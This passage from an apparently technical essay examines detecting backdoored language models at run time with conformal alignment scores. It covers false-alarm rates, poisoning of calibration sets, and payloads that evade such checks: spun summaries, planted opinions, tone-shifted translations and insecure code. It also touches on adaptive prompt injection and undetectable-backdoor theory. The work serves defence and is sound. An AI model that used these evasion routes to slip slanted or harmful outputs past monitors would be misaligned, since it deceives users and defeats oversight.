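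Their full method caught 96.2% of those steps. It uses the distance only as a first filter, then changes the instruction to see whether the agent's internal state changes with it, and blurs parts of the screen to find any region with too much influence. A triggered agent responded far less to the new instruction than a clean one. This differs from comparing a finished output with its input, but here too the relation between input and output exposed an attack that looked ordinary by itself. Kou and colleagues chose the final formula after seeing results on these backdoors. On two further models they had held back, the method caught 97.5% and 88.3%.

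The guarantee on false alarms also holds only if clean traffic resembles the calibration set. For example, a bound set on news translations gives little information about the false alarm rate on poetry. *RPP* (2026), another backdoor detector with a conformal threshold, depends on the same condition.

False alarms may fall on a few users even when the overall rate is right. In Kou and colleagues' tests, the first filter stopped the most unusual clean steps, about 5% of the total. The full method then flagged roughly one in seven of those, and every false alarm came from this group. In a translation service, the false alarms might fall on people who write in dialect.

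Using one bound for several tasks causes a similar problem. Good chat replies fit their inputs less closely than good translations do. If chat makes up a tenth of the traffic and causes all the false alarms, a 1% false-alarm rate overall means a 10% rate for chat. The same bound is too lax for translation, where even a fairly poor match may be suspicious. Separate bounds would fix both problems, but each needs its own clean pairs.

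### Ten attacks in a million queries

Suppose a service handles a million queries, ten of which contain the trigger. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the defence wrongly flags about 10,000 clean queries. If it also catches all ten attacks, roughly one alarm in a thousand is real. A person who spent two minutes on each alarm would need more than 330 hours to check them all.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be 0.001%. Conformal calibration at that rate needs at least 99,999 clean pairs, and with exactly that many, the bound would be the highest score among them. A single bad translation in the calibration set could then raise the bound so high that most payloads would score below it.

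The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure judges many queries together to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. It sorts the p-values of m queries and finds the largest j for which the jth smallest is at most qj/m, where q is the share of alarms that the defender will allow to be false. It then flags the j queries with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below q with conformal p-values.

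The procedure doesn't make up for a small calibration set. With 999 clean pairs, no p-value can be lower than 0.001. If q is 10% and m is a million, the procedure can't flag anything unless at least 10,000 queries have that lowest value, and only about 1,000 clean queries will. It would almost certainly flag nothing, including the ten attacks. To be able to flag as few as ten queries, it would need about a million clean pairs.

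The harm from 10,000 false alarms depends on what the service does after each one. If it refuses to answer, 10,000 people go without a translation. If it sends the sentence to a second, independent translator, it uses 1% more computation and perhaps returns some slightly worse translations. Nobody has to review the alarms in that case, but the operator also won't learn of any attack.

### Letting the bound follow the traffic

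Clean traffic changes over time. If a translation service gains a law firm as a customer, long contract clauses may fit their translations less closely than news sentences did, which would push the false alarm rate above 1% even without an attack.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, designed a rule for adjusting a conformal bound as data arrive. They tested it on forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate, where a fixed bound clearly failed for four of 12 shares and the adaptive one did well for all 12. Applied to false alarms, the rule is

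αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ)

Here α is still the target, and αₜ is the rate the defence uses at query t to pick its bound from the clean scores. The error eₜ is 1 if query t caused a false alarm and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the step size.

With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.005 (the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments), a false alarm lowers αₜ by 0.00495 and every other query raises it by 0.00005. One false alarm in 100 queries therefore leaves αₜ unchanged. If the law firm's contracts cause false alarms more often than that, αₜ falls, the bound rises, and false alarms become less frequent. If traffic becomes easier and false alarms drop below that rate, αₜ rises and the bound falls.

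Gibbs and Candès prove that after T queries the average error differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

where α₁ is the starting value. In this example that is 199/T, so after 19,900 queries the average false alarm rate can't exceed 2%, whatever the traffic looks like. The result covers the average over the whole period. The rate could still be far too high for a week and close to zero for the next.

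The step size γ suits the 10% target false-alarm rate used in the share-price test better than a 1% target. Starting from αₜ = 0.01, three false alarms in a row lower αₜ to −0.00485. The rule then makes the bound infinite, and the defence flags nothing for about the next 97 queries. A smaller γ avoids these gaps but follows real changes more slowly, and it weakens the guarantee because γ is in the denominator.

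Applying the rule also requires knowing which alarms were false. A share-price forecast can be compared with the actual price the next day, but a translation service finds out only if somebody checks the output. Outputs that pass need no checking, because they can't be false alarms. Even so, if 1% of queries raise an alarm, a million queries produce 10,000 alarms to review. The reviewer has to read both languages and be able to recognise a payload. If the payload looks like a clumsy translation, the reviewer may record the alarm as false, and the rule will then raise the bound in response to an attack.

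Skipping the review is worse. If the service counts every alarm as false, the rule keeps the total number of alarms at 1% of queries. A burst of triggered requests then loosens the bounds just as a new customer with unusual documents would, which weakens the defence during an attack.

### Hostile traffic

A service could instead periodically replace its calibration pairs with recent ones, but it would then have to decide what to do with flagged outputs. Suppose the new set of 999 pairs includes them without review, and 20 of its outputs are triggered and score higher than every clean one. The 990th score is then in the middle of the triggered group, and the defence will miss about half of similar attacks.

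Leaving out everything flagged has the opposite effect. Each new set lacks the top 1% of clean scores, so the next bound is lower. Even if the traffic never changes, the defence flags about 2% of clean traffic after one replacement and more than 10% after ten. The service needs to review some alarms to avoid both problems.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) examines how far an attacker can shift a detector that learns from its own traffic. The detector, a type common in network security, flags anything too far from a continually updated average of past examples. If it keeps only a fixed number of examples, an attacker can shift the average in proportion to the number of hostile examples they send. Keeping every example makes the number of hostile examples needed grow exponentially with the size of the shift, but it also makes the detector too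 slow to follow legitimate changes.

Kloft and Laskov found two limits that help a great deal. If the attacker can supply only a small share of the traffic, the shift in the detector levels off at a small fraction of its radius. The operator can also stop updating when false alarms become too frequent, since shifting the detector towards an attack tends to make it reject ordinary traffic. Their experiments with real web traffic agreed with the analysis. They also mention a cruder tactic, sending so much junk that the operator gives up on the alarms and switches the detector off.

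These results are for a detector with a moving centre. A conformal bound on alignment scores would behave somewhat differently, but the same precautions seem sensible. A translation service could cap the number of calibration pairs it takes from any one customer, and keep an older set of checked pairs that no customer can alter. If a new bound would let through much more than the old set justifies, a person should look at the recent traffic before the service adopts the new bound. The law firm's contracts would cause extra false alarms until then.

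## Which backdoors would pass such a check?

An alignment score can flag an output only if the output fits its input badly. Many payloads fit badly, but some fit about as well as a correct answer, and one kind may fit better. The table below sorts six payloads roughly by how far they depart from a legitimate answer. Its entries are predictions based on how the score works, not test results.

| Payload | Effect on the score | Reason |
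|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fixed sentence | Large fall | It shares no meaning with the input |
| Insult | Large fall in translation, little in conversation | An insult can be a relevant reply |
| Compliance with a harmful request | None, or a rise | The answer does what the user asked |
| Slanted but accurate summary | Little or none | The source supports each statement |
| Working code with a security flaw | Little or none | The program does what the user asked |
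| One altered number | Little with embeddings, more with an entailment model | Nearly all of the text is correct |

If a translation model turns "The train leaves at noon" into an insult, the score should fall. But if a chatbot answers "I failed my exam" with "That's because you're stupid", the reply is relevant to the input, so the score may not fall.

A backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests could even raise the score, because a detailed answer matches the subject of the request more closely than a clean model's refusal, such as "I can't help with that". If the clean calibration pairs include refusals, the bound has to be loose enough to let most of them through, and the harmful answer will then pass easily. BEAT targets this payload directly, but it did badly when other researchers tested it.

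Insecure code passes for a similar reason. Suppose a user asks for a login page and gets one that works but stores passwords without encrypting them. The user didn't mention encryption, so nothing in the code conflicts with the request.

### One wrong word in a long text

A simple model shows why embeddings can miss a small change. Suppose an embedding is the average of the vectors of a text's tokens, and that these vectors have equal length and lie at right angles to one another. If a payload replaces one token out of n, the cosine similarity between the old text and the new one is

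(n − 1) / n

This similarity is 0.95 for a 20-token sentence and 0.995 for a 200-token answer. Adding the word "not" to a 20-token sentence gives √(20/21), or about 0.98. A correct paraphrase that replaces half of the tokens gives only 0.5, so this embedding would rank the false sentence well above the correct paraphrase.

Real embedding models take context into account and place synonyms close together, so they handle paraphrases much better than this. But they may also place "200" and "2,000" close together, because both numbers appear in similar sentences. Before relying on an embedding model, a defender should test it on pairs of sentences that differ only in a number or a "not", and compare the drop in similarity with the ordinary variation among clean outputs.

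A short addition to a long answer poses the same problem. If nine tenths of an output's embedding comes from a good answer and one tenth from an unrelated slogan, its similarity to the good answer alone is 0.9/√(0.9² + 0.1²), or 0.994. Scoring each sentence separately would expose the slogan but wouldn't help much with a wrong digit in an otherwise correct sentence.

The backward probability from Sun and colleagues' work has a similar weakness because it averages over the input tokens. Suppose the English input contains "200" and the German output contains "2.000", the German way of writing 2,000. The backward model might give "200" a log probability of −8 instead of −1. Over a 20-token sentence, this lowers the average by only 0.35 per token, which ordinary rewording could also do. Using the least probable token instead of the average would make the error easier to detect, but unusual names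 would then cause more false alarms.

The defender can check numbers by extracting them from both texts and comparing them, which takes almost no compute. However, the check needs rules for German punctuation, for translators who convert miles to kilometres, and for summaries with rounded figures.

### Summaries with a chosen sentiment

*Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, July 2021) describes a backdoor whose outputs are meant to be valid. When a text mentions a certain name, a "spinned" model still summarises it, but is designed to make the summary positive, or whatever else the attacker wants. This is possible because most texts have many acceptable summaries. The attacker doesn't need to control the text, because any text that mentions the name can trigger the backdoor.

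Their longer paper from December 2021, *Spinning Language Models*, tested this on a summariser with 140 million parameters, using BBC news articles. When the articles contained the trigger, a sentiment classifier rated 65.3% of the spinned model's summaries as positive, compared with 41.2% for the original model. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary on a scale from 0 to 100, fell only from 41.7 to 40.2. Without the trigger, the spinned model looked much like the original, with a ROUGE-1 score of 41.9 and 40.3% of its summaries rated positive.

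ROUGE compares a summary with a human-written one, which a run-time defender doesn't have, and it doesn't measure truth. In one published example, the spinned model summarised an article about an old mining area in Scotland. It placed West Lothian on the banks of the River Clyde, which doesn't flow through it, and described "a strong sense of optimism about the future". Yet this summary had a ROUGE-1 score of 37.3, higher than the 32.1 of the original model's summary. An entailment model might well have rejected it. So the results show that a summary can be slanted with very little loss of word overlap with the human-written one, but not that spinned summaries would pass every check against the source.

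The attack also worked less well on Newsroom, a collection of articles from 38 publishers, where the share of positive summaries rose only from 48.9% to 51.3% and ROUGE-1 fell by 3.7 points. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that some texts are too negative for any coherent summary to be positive. When they tested a larger model, with 406 million parameters, ROUGE-1 fell slightly more (by 2.2 points) and the share of positive summaries rose less (by 19.8 points instead of about 24), although they expected larger models to do better.

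### Answers with a chosen opinion

Newer chat models can also be trained to give slanted answers. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) calls bias manipulation a subtler threat than the fixed responses that most earlier work studied. Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda AI*, fine-tuned four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to take a negative view of one public figure, whom they don't name. They asked 100 questions about the person's career, public statements, music and fashion. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated 73% to 88% of the answers as negative, depending on the fine-tuned model. On unrelated questions, 62% to 71% of the answers were positive.

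About 92% of the answers on the public figure opened in a negative tone, and about 87% used phrases such as "supposedly influential". Such answers are still about the person and address the question, so the score should not fall. An entailment model can't check the opinion either, because the question contains no facts that would support or contradict it.

### A defensible choice of words

Translation leaves less room for a slant than summarisation does. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov applied model spinning to a German-to-English translator, the share of outputs with the attacker's chosen sentiment rose from 31.2% to 53.6%, but BLEU fell from 39.4 to 32.1. In one example, an escaped lion became a "disgraced" lion. The source doesn't mention disgrace, so a good alignment score could detect the addition.

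Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OPBACKDOOR*, studied models that favour or disfavour particular products when translating customer reviews into Chinese or Spanish. The models do this only when a word in the review has several possible translations with different tones, by picking the one that suits the attacker. When the criticism was too plain to soften, they translated it faithfully at least 97% of the time.

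The researchers asked three commercial language models, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5, whether the model that wrote each manipulated translation had a backdoor. They asked each judge five times and counted a translation as undetected only if all five answers were no. The judges missed more than 99% of the translations when they saw only the source and the output. A simple alignment score such as cosine similarity would probably do no better, since these judges are far more capable.

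The question they faced was broad, though. A judge asked to compare the tone of the review with the tone of the translation might have done better. In one example, the backdoored model translated the phrase "flimsy design" favourably. Xue and colleagues treat this as preserving the meaning, but "flimsy" is a criticism, and a strict translator could call the result an error.

### Comparing many outputs

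A slant that is invisible in one output can become obvious across many. If a company's name raises the share of positive summaries from 41% to 65%, one positive summary proves almost nothing. But over 100 articles, the standard error of a 41% share is about 5 percentage points, so a rise of 24 points would be very unlikely by chance. The normal share for that company is hard to know, though, because a good year could also raise it.

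Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov avoid this problem by using the same articles with and without the name. Their defence starts with a list of possible triggers. It inserts each one into a set of test articles, embeds the model's summaries of the original and altered articles, and averages the distance between them. A name is suspicious if

(x − M) / (1.4826 × MAD) > 2.24

where x is the average distance for that name, M is the median over all the names, and MAD is the median distance from M. If M is 0.20 and MAD is 0.02, a name with an average distance of 0.30 scores 3.4, so the defence flags it.

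In a test on three spinned models with a list of 40 company names, the defence correctly picked out the trigger, "Twitter". "Facebook" also scored high in a spinned model, perhaps because it has a similar meaning. The result suggests that embeddings reflect a slant if the defender averages over enough texts. But the defender has to guess the trigger well enough to put it on the list, and each name requires a run through the whole test set. With 40 names and the 11,332 BBC test articles, that is about 450,000 summaries. The defence could also raise false alarms. If the distances for clean names were independent and normally distributed, a clean model would have at least one of 40 names above the threshold about 40% of the time.

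Min and colleagues compare models instead. Their audit, RAVEN, asks five models the same question six times each. It groups each model's answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups' shares. If five answers agree and one doesn't, the entropy is 0.45 with natural logarithms, above the audit's threshold of 0.3, so in practice a model has to be unanimous to count as suspicious. The final score is

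S = 0.4 × confidence + 0.6 × divergence

where confidence is high when the entropy is low, and divergence measures how far the model's main answer differs from those of the other models. Both run from 0 to 100, and RAVEN flags a score of at least 85.

On the four models with the planted opinion, RAVEN flagged between 71% and 100% of the prompts about the public figure. It also flagged unmodified models on nine of 12 sensitive topics. In one case, an unmodified Llama 3.1 model was consistently negative about the same public figure. Min and colleagues therefore treat a flag as a reason for human review, not as proof of an attack. Generating thirty answers to one question and comparing them is practical in an audit but not on every request.

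Matched cases also exposed a backdoor in Xue and colleagues' second experiment. Their coding assistants write correct programs, but add far too much documentation when the user both asks for documentation and insults the assistant. Judges who saw one such prompt and its answer missed the backdoor about 99% of the time. When they saw four versions of the same prompt, with and without the insult and with and without the request for documentation, they missed it only 10% to 18% of the time.

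Showing the judges the model's reasoning made them miss 97% to 99% again, because the reasoning offered an innocent purpose for each comment. Adding the four versions of a second programming problem brought the misses back down to between 7% and 18%. The researchers report no false alarms on unmodified models when the judges saw the four versions without the reasoning, but they report no false-alarm test for the two-problem comparison. The judges were also given the right comparison, but a defender who doesn't suspect that insults matter has no reason to try a request with and without one.

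### Adding separate checks

A defender could keep the alignment score to catch unrelated outputs and add other checks for payloads that fit the input. Each of these checks needs fairly little compute compared with generating a second answer, but each has its own errors.

A sentiment classifier alone would be a poor check for slanted summaries. Flagging every positive summary in the BBC test would catch 65% of the triggered ones and wrongly flag 40% of the clean ones. Comparing the summary's sentiment with the article's makes more sense, because a glowing summary of a neutral article would stand out. This comparison should also help with the product reviews, but it would miss a neutrally worded summary that leaves out one side's best argument.

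A harmfulness filter suits the backdoors that make a model comply with dangerous requests. Its false alarms will mostly affect people with legitimate questions about medicine, weapons or crime. For code, a scanner can look for known kinds of flaw, such as unencrypted passwords, but it can't recognise a flaw that depends on what the program is for, such as a page that shows one customer another customer's bills. A programmer also has to review the scanner's false alarms.

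Combining checks also raises the false alarm rate. Four independent checks that each flag 1% of clean outputs would together flag 3.9% (1 − 0.99⁴). The defender could keep the total near 1% by lowering each check's rate to 0.25%, but conformal calibration would then need at least 399 clean examples per check, and every check would miss more attacks.

A bigger problem is that the defender again has to guess the payload. Separate checks cover only the attacker's aims that the defender anticipated, so an advertisement for a product might pass all four.

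### Restricting the task

The other reply is to use the score only for tasks that allow little variation in the answer. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that spinning is impossible when a task has a single correct output, such as labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on. Any change is then an error. Copying the date and total from an invoice comes close to this, and the defender can check the output against the invoice exactly.

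Restricting the task takes little away from such a service, but an operator who wants a general assistant would have to give up most of what the assistant does. Translation falls in between. An alignment score should work well for technical manuals and less well for reviews or political speeches, where tone matters and the translator has more choice.

### Why fixed attacks make a defence look better

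A test with a fixed payload measures how well a defence handles that payload. An attacker who knows about the alignment score would choose a different one. If s(x, y) is the score, b is the bound and h(y) is the harm that output y would do, the defender should care about

max h(y), over all y with s(x, y) ≥ b

The worst output that still passes the check might be harmless for an invoice service, but it could be very harmful for a chatbot that gives medical advice, even if the defence catches every unrelated sentence in a benchmark.

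Prompt injection, a related threat, gives some idea of how much fixed tests can mislead. An attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or other material that an agent reads while working for a user. The model has no backdoor, and the attacker can revise the instructions after seeing how the deployed agent responds. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed attacks with adaptive ones. On a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, the most successful fixed attack against each defence had an average success rate of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. Some defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of the adaptive ones.

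The size of the gap is uncertain. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones on only 40, which the researchers call a vulnerable subset. If those 40 cases were easier to attack, some of the gap comes from how they were chosen. The gap was also smaller, at 11.5 percentage points, on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters.

He and colleagues attribute the failures to most of the defences looking for text that resembles an injection, which an attacker can reword. Their own defence trains the agent to reason about whether each action follows from the user's task. It kept the success rate of every adaptive attack below 10%, with averages of 2.9% and 3.8% on the two models. This is encouraging for the general idea of checking behaviour against the request. But a slanted summary would be harder for such a check to catch than these attacks, because sending money to a stranger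 plainly departs from a request to summarise an email.

A backdoor attacker can't revise the payload once the model is deployed. Staying close to a normal answer can also weaken the attack. In one of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's settings, triggered summaries kept a ROUGE-1 score of 41.9, but only 40.8% were positive, so the spin had disappeared. Judging by the product reviews, this trade-off won't always protect the defender, because the attacker may want only one favourable word.

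### What theory can tell a defender

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) is a theoretical study of whether a defender could recognise a trigger, even with full access to the model. It treats run-time detection as a game. The attacker picks a range of inputs and a function f that answers each input with 0 or 1. One input, x*, is then picked at random as the trigger. The attacker replaces f with a backdoored function f* that gives the other answer on x* but differs from f on at most a small share ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must work out which.

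The defender has a chance because the trigger is chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, they could arrange things so that either function might be the original or the backdoored version.

If computing power is unlimited, the defender's chance of failure is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker can choose from, up to 50%, the failure rate of guessing. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which the functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. For functions that answer 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, the VC dimension is 1, because no threshold gives 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger.

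In the winning strategy, the defender runs the function on a sample of other inputs, uses those answers to predict its answer on the suspicious input, and repeats this with fresh samples. If most of the predictions disagree with the function's actual answer, the defender rejects the input. Each sample has to be large enough to learn from but small enough that it probably contains no corrupted answers, so its size is about 1/(5ε). With a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, each sample has 200,000 inputs, and the learning error of each prediction is at most 1,000/200,000, or 0.5%.

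The VC dimension of a large neural network can exceed its number of weights, so a model with billions of weights would need an ε well below one in a billion for this guarantee to be useful. The general strategy also takes far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists whenever a fast learning method does, and sometimes when the defence can use the function's structure. A decision tree, for example, reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If inputs are uniformly random, a defender can reject any input that requires unusually many questions, because a backdoor for one rare input must be at the end of a long branch.

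They also prove that no fast defence works for every function that a reasonably small circuit can compute. The proof relies on the cryptographic assumptions that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Such obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two similar-sized programs that behave identically.

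Other results concern finding a backdoor by examining the model before anyone uses the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a backdoor can be undetectable to anyone who can only query the model, according to *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024). That paper extends the result to defenders who can read all the weights, provided that the developer obfuscates the model before releasing it. For language models, it also assumes a steganographic function, which hides information inside ordinary-looking text. It describes its constructions as "purely theoretical".

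These results rule out a general guarantee, but ordinary backdoors may still be possible to find. The hardest cases rely on deliberate obfuscation. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce obfuscation in that form, though they think a trained model could be obscure in a looser sense. Their positive results don't directly apply to real attacks either, because a real attacker usually chooses the trigger.

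The game also leaves out the information that an alignment score uses. Its functions output only 0 or 1, and neither output looks wrong by itself. If a translator outputs an unrelated malicious sentence, the defender can see that it doesn't match the input, however well the mechanism is hidden. But an honest summary and a slanted one may both be acceptable for the same article, so the defender is then in a position much closer to the game.
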